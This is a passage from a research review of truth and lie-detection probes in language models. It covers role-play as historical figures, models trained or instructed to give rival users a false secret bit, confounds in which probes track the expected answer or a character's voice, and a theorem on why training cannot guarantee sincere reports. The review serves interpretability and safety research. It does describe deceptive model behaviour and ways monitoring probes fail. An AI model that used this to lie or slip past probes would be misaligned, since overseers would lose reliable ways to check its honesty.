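The figure for examples may be low because Llama adopted the role only weakly. When asked who it was, it answered in character only half the time after 32 examples, compared with 100% after a system prompt and 98% after fine-tuning.

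The gaps are also smaller than they look, because raw probe scores have no fixed unit. The researchers rescaled the scores so that false plain statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. On that scale, fine-tuning raised Llama's score for claims believed in the character's era but false today by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86. Even when the model spoke fluently as Darwin, the probe scored claims about the aether closer to false statements than to true ones.

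Character training had a larger effect, but the measured size depended on the probe. At layer 56, the rescaled gap was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model and 0.04 with the original frozen probe. The original direction with a new scale gave 0.39, so the researchers attribute the 0.04 to the old scale.

For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice, which makes models behave badly in general (emergent misalignment). In Llama, this raised the readings by 0.28 for claims that denied or praised historical atrocities. The model also defended false claims about neutral subjects, so the training may have made it more stubborn as well as changed its view of history.

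Two details weaken the evidence that the gaps are specific to each character. First, several supporting analyses used Llama's layer 30, where the probe had failed the chat-format check. Second, when one of these analyses compared different sets of 32 examples, facts about the right character gave a gap of 0.88, but facts about the other characters also gave a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts gave about 0.35. In Qwen, however, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

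### Endorsement, likelihood and truth

The truth probe might have detected only what the character would say. To check this, the researchers fitted another probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims. It was 95% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, as expected for two random directions. The model evidently has information about which falsehoods people of a period accepted, but the truth probe mostly doesn't detect it.

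Ying and colleagues showed that a plain cosine similarity is weak evidence for this. A classifier using only the words might also distinguish real Victorian theories from invented claims. The truth probe's scores are more direct evidence. They were about equally low for the two groups of falsehoods (−1.10 and −0.97) and much higher for claims that were true in both periods (0.41).

The researchers' warning that their probe may track coherence or likelihood matters most here, because era-believed claims are plausible-sounding falsehoods. Likelihood alone could produce the gap. After a description of Darwin, a sentence about the aether is more predictable than an invented claim about barnacles. A probe that partly tracked likelihood would score the aether sentence higher even if the model's view of the aether hadn't changed. The separate endorsement direction doesn't rule this out, because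 likelihood differs from endorsement. A better control would compare era-believed and era-false claims that are equally likely after the Darwin prompt.

The probe could also understate the change. If the model did adopt Darwin's beliefs while playing him, it might encode them along the endorsement direction, with little change along the truth direction. So a steady reading on a frozen truth probe isn't enough to show that the model adopts no new beliefs in the role.

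### Playing a character or having a belief

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot only ever plays characters. The underlying model continues text, and if the text begins by describing a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say. The conversation can later extend or overwrite that description, and the character changes with it.

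"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. If a user asks a model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it doesn't settle on one. When the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name different objects that all fit its earlier replies. The paper argues that the model keeps a range of possible characters open in the same way, and that no speaker with its own views lies behind them. On this view, a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final may call France the reigning champions without literally believing it, because it is playing a character who was well informed before that final.

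On this account, a truth probe could at best detect what the usual assistant character believes. Darwin's views would belong to another character, and neither character's views would be the model's own.

On the rival view, a state is a context-bound belief if it is stable within a role and guides what the model does in that role. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest one version, in which each conversation produces a separate agent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and are tied to a conversation's memory. As Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?*, a system has a quasi-belief if attributing the belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour, regardless of its internal workings.

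In a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers says that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher, replies with a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines, including "I was born in 1917." It seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. But if it only plays Kennedy, anyone who says it realizes the assistant needs to explain the difference. One possible answer is that the model was extensively trained to be the assistant, but this would make it harder to defend the claim that a model has beliefs in a role it was only briefly prompted to play.

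The two views are hard to test against each other because a model that plays a believer well behaves like one that believes. Berger and Dung add that role-play theories often make unclear predictions. Shanahan and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which a false answer is regenerated several times. Made-up answers should vary a lot, while errors the character sincerely accepts should hardly vary. A deceptive character's lies may also stay the same across regenerations, but they should change depending on what the listener knows. This test distinguishes honest characters from dishonest ones, but it can't show whether the model has beliefs or is only playing a character that does.

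Suppose a model plays a Victorian doctor who blames cholera on foul air. Both views expect the doctor to defend the theory and to recommend clearing away rubbish. They differ on three further observations:

- A user mentions that their own child is ill after drinking from a well. If the model starts treating the water as dangerous, its usual view is still guiding it, which favours role-play. If it applies the foul-air theory even to practical decisions outside the story, that favours a context-bound belief.
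- Someone in the story presents evidence that cases cluster around one pump. A believer should respond to the evidence, while a performer may respond only to a change in the script. Readings that swing with each turn of a staged argument therefore favour role-play.
- Researchers change the activations during the role. If weakening the usual view alters the model's decisions, the model is still using that view. If only changes to the doctor's view matter, the belief account is stronger.

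The behavioural results for historical characters mostly suggest shallow role-play. The researchers wrote a claim into the model's reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Fine-tuned Llama models defended 14% of claims believed in the character's era but 65% of claims that were also true, often backing down while still speaking as the character. Darwin would have had no reason to abandon the aether so much more readily than a true claim he also believed, so something other than his views must have influenced the replies.

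After character training, Llama defended 62% of claims believed in the character's era and reasoned consistently from 70% of them. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This looks much more like belief. But the character's description was in the prompt during evaluation, so it isn't clear whether the change would appear without it.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between stating an answer and endorsing it. They told models to give false answers and to rate, in the same reply, how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. The models generally rated their willingness to defend an answer higher than its chance of being correct. This result is consistent with role-play, although the models had already been told that the answers should be false.

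A defender of the role-play view could attribute even a very stable belief to the character, and the disagreement would then be partly about what to call the believer. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models without further training, and they allowed that such training might blur the line between the model and its characters. Shanahan's later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing at having desires or a self and really having them.

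### Lie detectors and flat-earthers

In the historical experiments, the probed claims appeared in the user's message, and the model might not have made them itself. Von Klinski and colleagues instead collected falsehoods that models produced in character. They used 15 characters whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma models answered 1,486 yes/no questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant.

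They count a false answer given in character as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer can harm a user whatever produced it. The definition doesn't settle whether the character, or the model in that role, believes the answer.

Most of the earlier probes separated the true and false answers well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for these tests and for their bracket test, in which the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction and the right one breaks it.

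| Probe's training data | Llama, separate prompts | Llama, same prompt | Gemma 4 31B, same prompt | Llama, bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Facts under honest or untruthful instructions (principal components) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
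| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The bracket test suggests that many of these probes track whether an answer follows the instructions. In ordinary training data, a true answer usually does, but under a flat-earther prompt it breaks character. The true answer is also less likely under that prompt, so a probe that tracks the likelihood of text would fail too.

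Their test of a character's private belief produced the most varied results. The prompt casts the model as Nora, who thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves it free to disagree with her. The probe trained on statements in a chat had an AUROC of 0.79 in Llama, 0.00 in Gemma 3 27B and 1.00 in Gemma 4 31B. The same training data therefore produced a probe that followed Nora's belief in one model and the facts in another.

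These cues can't explain every failure. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for misleading cues but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character. A committed flat-earther who has just called the Earth flat would deny lying, but so would an actor who stays in character, so the denial fits both views.

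Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on affirmative and negated statements in a chat, plus questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. They labelled all the answers by whether they were factually correct. The training data contained no characters with false worldviews, yet the probe's average AUROC stayed at or above 0.90 in all three models. This is good evidence that the earlier probes missed an available signal, and that a probe can still read the assistant's usual view while the model plays someone else. The result doesn't show that the model uses that view, or that it has no separate view in the role.

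The true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the character, even when both followed the same prompt, so a probe could partly detect the assistant's voice rather than only truth. For example, the assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" for the Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist says it is "obvious" that the government faked it. True answers written in the character's voice would be a useful control.

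The new probe did worst on fictional characters. In Gemma 3, its AUROC was only 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For that character, "Is a winged horse a living animal?" could be a question about the story's world, so part of the failure may come from the question changing meaning. The tests used single exchanges, so they don't show whether this probe would stay accurate in a conversation like the one about chakras.

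### Anna's blue cup

A model may need to keep two incompatible answers available even when it isn't playing a character. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual colour.

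The researchers looked for where a model stores the colour by copying a small part of its activation on one text into its activation on another. If the colour is red in the first text and blue in the second, copying the right part makes the model answer "red". They trained a method to find that part on questions about Anna's belief and tested the same part on questions about reality, then did the reverse.

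| Measure | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: transfer between belief and reality | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Selection: largest effect on the wrong type of question | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

A transfer of 1 would mean that the part worked as well on the other type of question as on its own type. A random part scored about 0.03. The part that controls the colour is therefore largely shared between the two types of question, and it doesn't determine whether the colour is Anna's or the real one.

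The selection happens at the end of the question. There, the researchers copied in part of the activation from a text about a different object in a different colour. The model switched between Anna's colour and the real colour of the original cup but never named the other object's colour, which suggests that the copied part doesn't carry a colour. Separate parts select belief and reality, as the bottom row shows, although the effect on the wrong type of question reached 0.28 in some additional Qwen tests.

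The models also use these parts when nothing has been copied. Removing the part for belief from OLMo-2 reduced its correct answers about Anna from 96% to 0%, and removing the part for reality reduced its other correct answers from 100% to 2%. Random removals had almost no effect.

Anna's belief can also come from what she saw. If she watched Ben paint the cup blue but missed someone repainting it red, the model has to infer that she thinks it is blue. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traced how a model retrieves what one character could see another do. In Steele and colleagues' tests, changing whom the observer saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases. In models without further training, the part that controlled a stated belief also controlled an inferred one, and vice versa, with a transfer of 0.74 to 0.97.

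In a Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour was in the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. But the part of the representation there that controlled the answer did not distinguish between the two. This is a warning for truth probes, because a probe can find a difference between belief and reality in a place where the model doesn't use it to choose an answer.

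Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, found that a part trained to select one kind of context, such as a belief, also worked for others, including paintings, dreams and films. Transfer ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 in three smaller models. They could also change the colour a model reported without changing the conclusion it drew by applying a rule to the colour. A similar experiment during role-play could test whether a character's statements and the model's decisions depend on the same information.

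These findings suggest a possible mechanism for context-dependence. A prompt to play Darwin might change which set of claims the model selects when it answers, without erasing the others. A probe applied to the model's answer might then follow the selected claims, while one applied to a statement in the user's message might not. That difference could help explain why readings flipped after the chakras conversation but barely moved for historical characters. This mechanism is speculative, because Steele and colleagues tested characters the model reads about, not ones it plays.

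The experiments also don't show what the model itself believes about the cup. The text supplies both colours, and the model has no other information about Anna's cup, so "reality" here means what the narrator says is real. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states count as beliefs. A closer test would give Anna a false belief about something the model learned in training, such as "Anna believes that Paris is in Italy", and leave out the sentence about reality. Researchers could then ask the model to play Anna and check whether the part that selects reality still retrieves France.

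## A game in which the truth and the expected answer come apart

A model that plays Darwin changes its voice, its likely next words and its answers together, so it is hard to tell which of these a probe has detected. Jayabahu used a much simpler game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the correct value and a rival the opposite value. Some models learned to do this from rewards, and others were instructed to in the prompt.

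In the main version, the model answers with a single letter, and each prompt gives a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. This stops a probe from succeeding just by detecting which letter comes next. The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

### One probe with two names

Suppose a researcher has seen the model deal only with allies and fits a truth probe on those trials. The table shows the four possible trials, with invented scores for a probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks the expected answer.

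| Trial | True bit | Expected answer | Score if the probe tracks the truth | Score if it tracks the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

On ally trials, the truth label and the expected-answer label are identical, so training a truth probe and an expected-answer probe on the same activations would produce the same probe. Testing that probe on more ally trials couldn't show whether it tracks the truth or the expected answer.

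On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Take any rival trial whose bit is 1 and any whose bit is 0. If the probe scores the first one higher, it has ranked the pair correctly by the truth and wrongly by the expected answer. If it scores the first one lower, the reverse is true, and a tie counts as half for each. Over all such pairs,

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(expected answer) = 1

This is arithmetic and would hold even for random scores, so it isn't evidence about the model. But it changes what a low score means, because a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials is also an expected-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9. We can therefore explain the low score without supposing that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu notes that probes trained only on affirmative sentences have the same problem, with polarity in place of the user's role.

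### Adding the rival trials

To separate the two labels, Jayabahu fitted a second probe on both ally and rival trials, with each trial labelled by its true bit. The table gives each probe's AUROC for the true bit at the last layer, on rival trials that neither probe was fitted on.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three training runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
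| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.006 means the probe's reading was almost perfectly inverted, so the probe had picked up some information. The score doesn't identify that information. The model was about to give the reversed bit, and the probe may have detected that answer.

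The mixed probe's score of 1.000 suggests that the activations contain more than the answer the model is about to give. If they held only the expected answer and the user's role, no linear probe could recover the bit for both kinds of user, because the bit equals the expected answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. The mixed probe is also not just the first probe with its sign reversed. That would make the cosine between them −1, but it was about 0.55 at layer 32 of Gemma. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, which would have shown whether it works for both kinds of user.

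The last two models never learned the game properly and gave every rival the same answer. Since the bit was 0 about half the time, this answer was false about half the time, which could easily be mistaken for occasional lying. The game still required the reversed bit, so a probe that tracked the expected answer would have scored near 0. But the ally-fitted probes mostly tracked the truth, so fitting a probe on ambiguous trials doesn't force it to invert. One plausible explanation is that these models never computed the reversed bit, which left only the true bit for the probe to track. If so, the inverted probes in the other models may have been tracking the answer the model was about to give, not the one the game required. The rewarded models with inverted probes hardly ever made mistakes, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities. The instructed Gemma model answered about a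 fifth of rival trials truthfully, and those trials could distinguish them, but Jayabahu did not report how the probe scored on them.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Refitting a probe in a new context usually improves its chance of finding a signal, but Jayabahu found a case where refitting reduced it. He tested Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler version of the game, in which the model answers with the bit itself, and worded the instruction to deceive rivals in fifteen ways, ranging from hints to demands that allowed no exceptions. He fitted one probe on the ally trials for a reference wording and froze it, then fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each of the other fourteen wordings.

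The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some wordings led the model to hide the truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest for the most forceful wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial for that wording correctly.

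The two probes read the same activations on the same rival trials, so the difference must come from the probes. The score of 0.080 therefore doesn't prove that the wording removed the truth from the activations. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the low score either, because the model deceived rivals equally often under another wording, on about 80% of trials, and the probe refitted for that wording scored 0.998.

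Refitting failed here because Jayabahu refitted only on ally trials, where the labels are still ambiguous, so a small change in the activations can switch the fit from one property to the other. The activations did change with the wording, and from layer 16 onwards they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials.

A low score from a frozen probe may mean only that the encoding has changed. Jayabahu fitted a mixed probe on prompts that state the bit, then applied it unchanged to prompts where the model has to work the bit out, and its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on both kinds of trial in the new task reached 1.000. It is safest to report both frozen and refitted probes, and to refit on trials where the candidate labels disagree.

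### Copying the bit and using it

An obvious weakness of the main experiments is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed probe for the rewarded Gemma model scored 1.000 from layer 4 onwards, so it may just have detected a copy of the digit.

Jayabahu therefore tried prompts that never give the bit's value. One says that two queues hold 74 and 21 items and that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is hard to explain by copying. But this model answered allies correctly only 73% of the time and deceived rivals only 55% of the time, and the ally-fitted probe never fell below 0.374. Three attempts to train models with rewards to play this version failed. So the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has appeared only when the prompt states the bit.

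The mixed probe also had twice as much training data, about 700 trials compared with 350. The extra data is unlikely to be the main reason for its success, because the labels agree on all ally trials and more of them couldn't have resolved the ambiguity, but Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts. The remedy also requires rival trials with known answers, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying won't have any.

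A model that reverses the bit for every rival must use the bit somewhere, but it doesn't have to use the direction that the mixed probe found. In the rewarded Gemma model, pushing the activations along that direction at layer 32 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Pushes had a larger effect in the instructed Gemma model. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with pushes along the mixed probe's direction, and from 16% to 93% with pushes along the ally-fitted direction.

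The direction that was worse at reading the truth was therefore better at changing the answer, as we would expect if it partly encoded the answer the model was about to give. Even this effect is hard to interpret, because Jayabahu pushed the same way on every trial, which could make the model favour "1" whatever the truth. The model may well have used the bit in earlier layers to work out its answer, then kept the original bit in later layers without using it. The mixed direction therefore hasn't met Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, and its perfect score shows only that a linear probe can recover the bit.

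### The earliest layer that works

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already described this ambiguity and found that it often does little harm. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob accepts an addition result whose first digit is one too high. They then trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's.

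The probes usually kept tracking the correct answer in middle layers but sometimes tracked the model's output instead in later layers. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also read the bit correctly in earlier layers and inverted it only in later ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does almost as well on its training context as it does at any layer. With the layer chosen this way, the best of their methods recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. This rule is more practical than mixed fitting because it needs no examples of false answers.

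However, the earliest layer where a probe seems to work may be one where only a shortcut is available. Jayabahu fitted a probe on comparisons that all used the same rule, so that the bit was 1 whenever the first quantity was larger. The probe scored 1.000 by layer 8. When he reversed the rule, its AUROC was below chance from layer 4 to layer 24 and exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20. The probe had learned which quantity was larger, which the model computes before it works out the bit.

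### Whichever feature is most prominent

Probes fitted without labels have an even worse version of this problem. The method that Burns and colleagues introduced looks for a probe that gives confident, opposite scores to the "yes" and "no" answers to a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can meet this condition perfectly. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives h to the "yes" answer and 1 − h to the "no" answer has

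consistency loss = (1 − h − (1 − h))² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The property could be that the correct answer is yes, or that the prompt contains the word "banana". The proof doesn't show which property a probe will find in practice, or even that a linear probe can express all of them.

Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The label-free methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character, Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

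A third experiment comes closer to testing belief. Example answers in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except that she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes fitted with Burns and colleagues' method then gave her wrong answers for companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. They expect more sophisticated consistency tests to have the same problem, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. But they acknowledge that in the film-review experiment, the probe might only have detected whether Alice's word and the proposed answer matched.

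Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution cut most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, while adding extra punctuation usually cut it by less than 5. When judging whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. One of these methods was a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, so labels for an easier task didn't prevent the problem. Combining several probes helped only partly.

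The opposite failure occurs when the target isn't prominent at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a label-free method that did no better than guessing when it had to pick the better of two poems and "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun.

Ally trials and label-free losses have the same flaw. Several properties satisfy each of them, and the researcher's intention does not determine which one the probe follows. A researcher can add cases where these properties give different answers, but needs labels to tell which property is the right one.

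### The model's own judgement

In the game, a probe could track either the truth or the expected answer. A belief probe could also track what the model takes to be true, which may differ from the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer maths problems and questions about film actors, then asked them separately whether they believed each answer was correct. Correctness and the model's judgement differ where a model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one. A probe should score the rejected right answers higher if it tracks correctness, and the endorsed wrong ones higher if it tracks the model's judgement.

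Lu used the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers in one subject as a direction, and applied it to the conflicting cases in the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the direction favoured the wrong answers that the model endorsed. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the question about the model's judgement, so the direction couldn't have been detecting an upcoming "yes".

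This makes it a bad correctness probe, but a belief probe should behave this way, since it should score sincere mistakes highly. The result still doesn't show that the direction tracks belief. Familiar-sounding answers may be easier to endorse, and Lu used only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, where its beliefs may be weak.

Comparing a probe with the model's judgement also works only if that judgement is sincere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that limits how far training can guarantee this. Suppose engineers train a model to say whether code is correct and grade every answer accurately. A model that reports its own view and a model that predicts the engineers' verdict could give identical answers throughout training, then differ only on bugs that the engineers would miss. If the training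 method does not favour one equally capable model over another, it may produce either one.

The argument has the same form as the one about ally trials, with two kinds of model in place of two labels. It implies that a good record on questions people can check doesn't guarantee sincere answers to questions they can't, and that a probe agreeing with those answers could be tracking the engineers' opinion too. It doesn't show that the second kind of model is likely. The argument covers only training that depends on a model's behaviour, so methods that also examine activations might do better.
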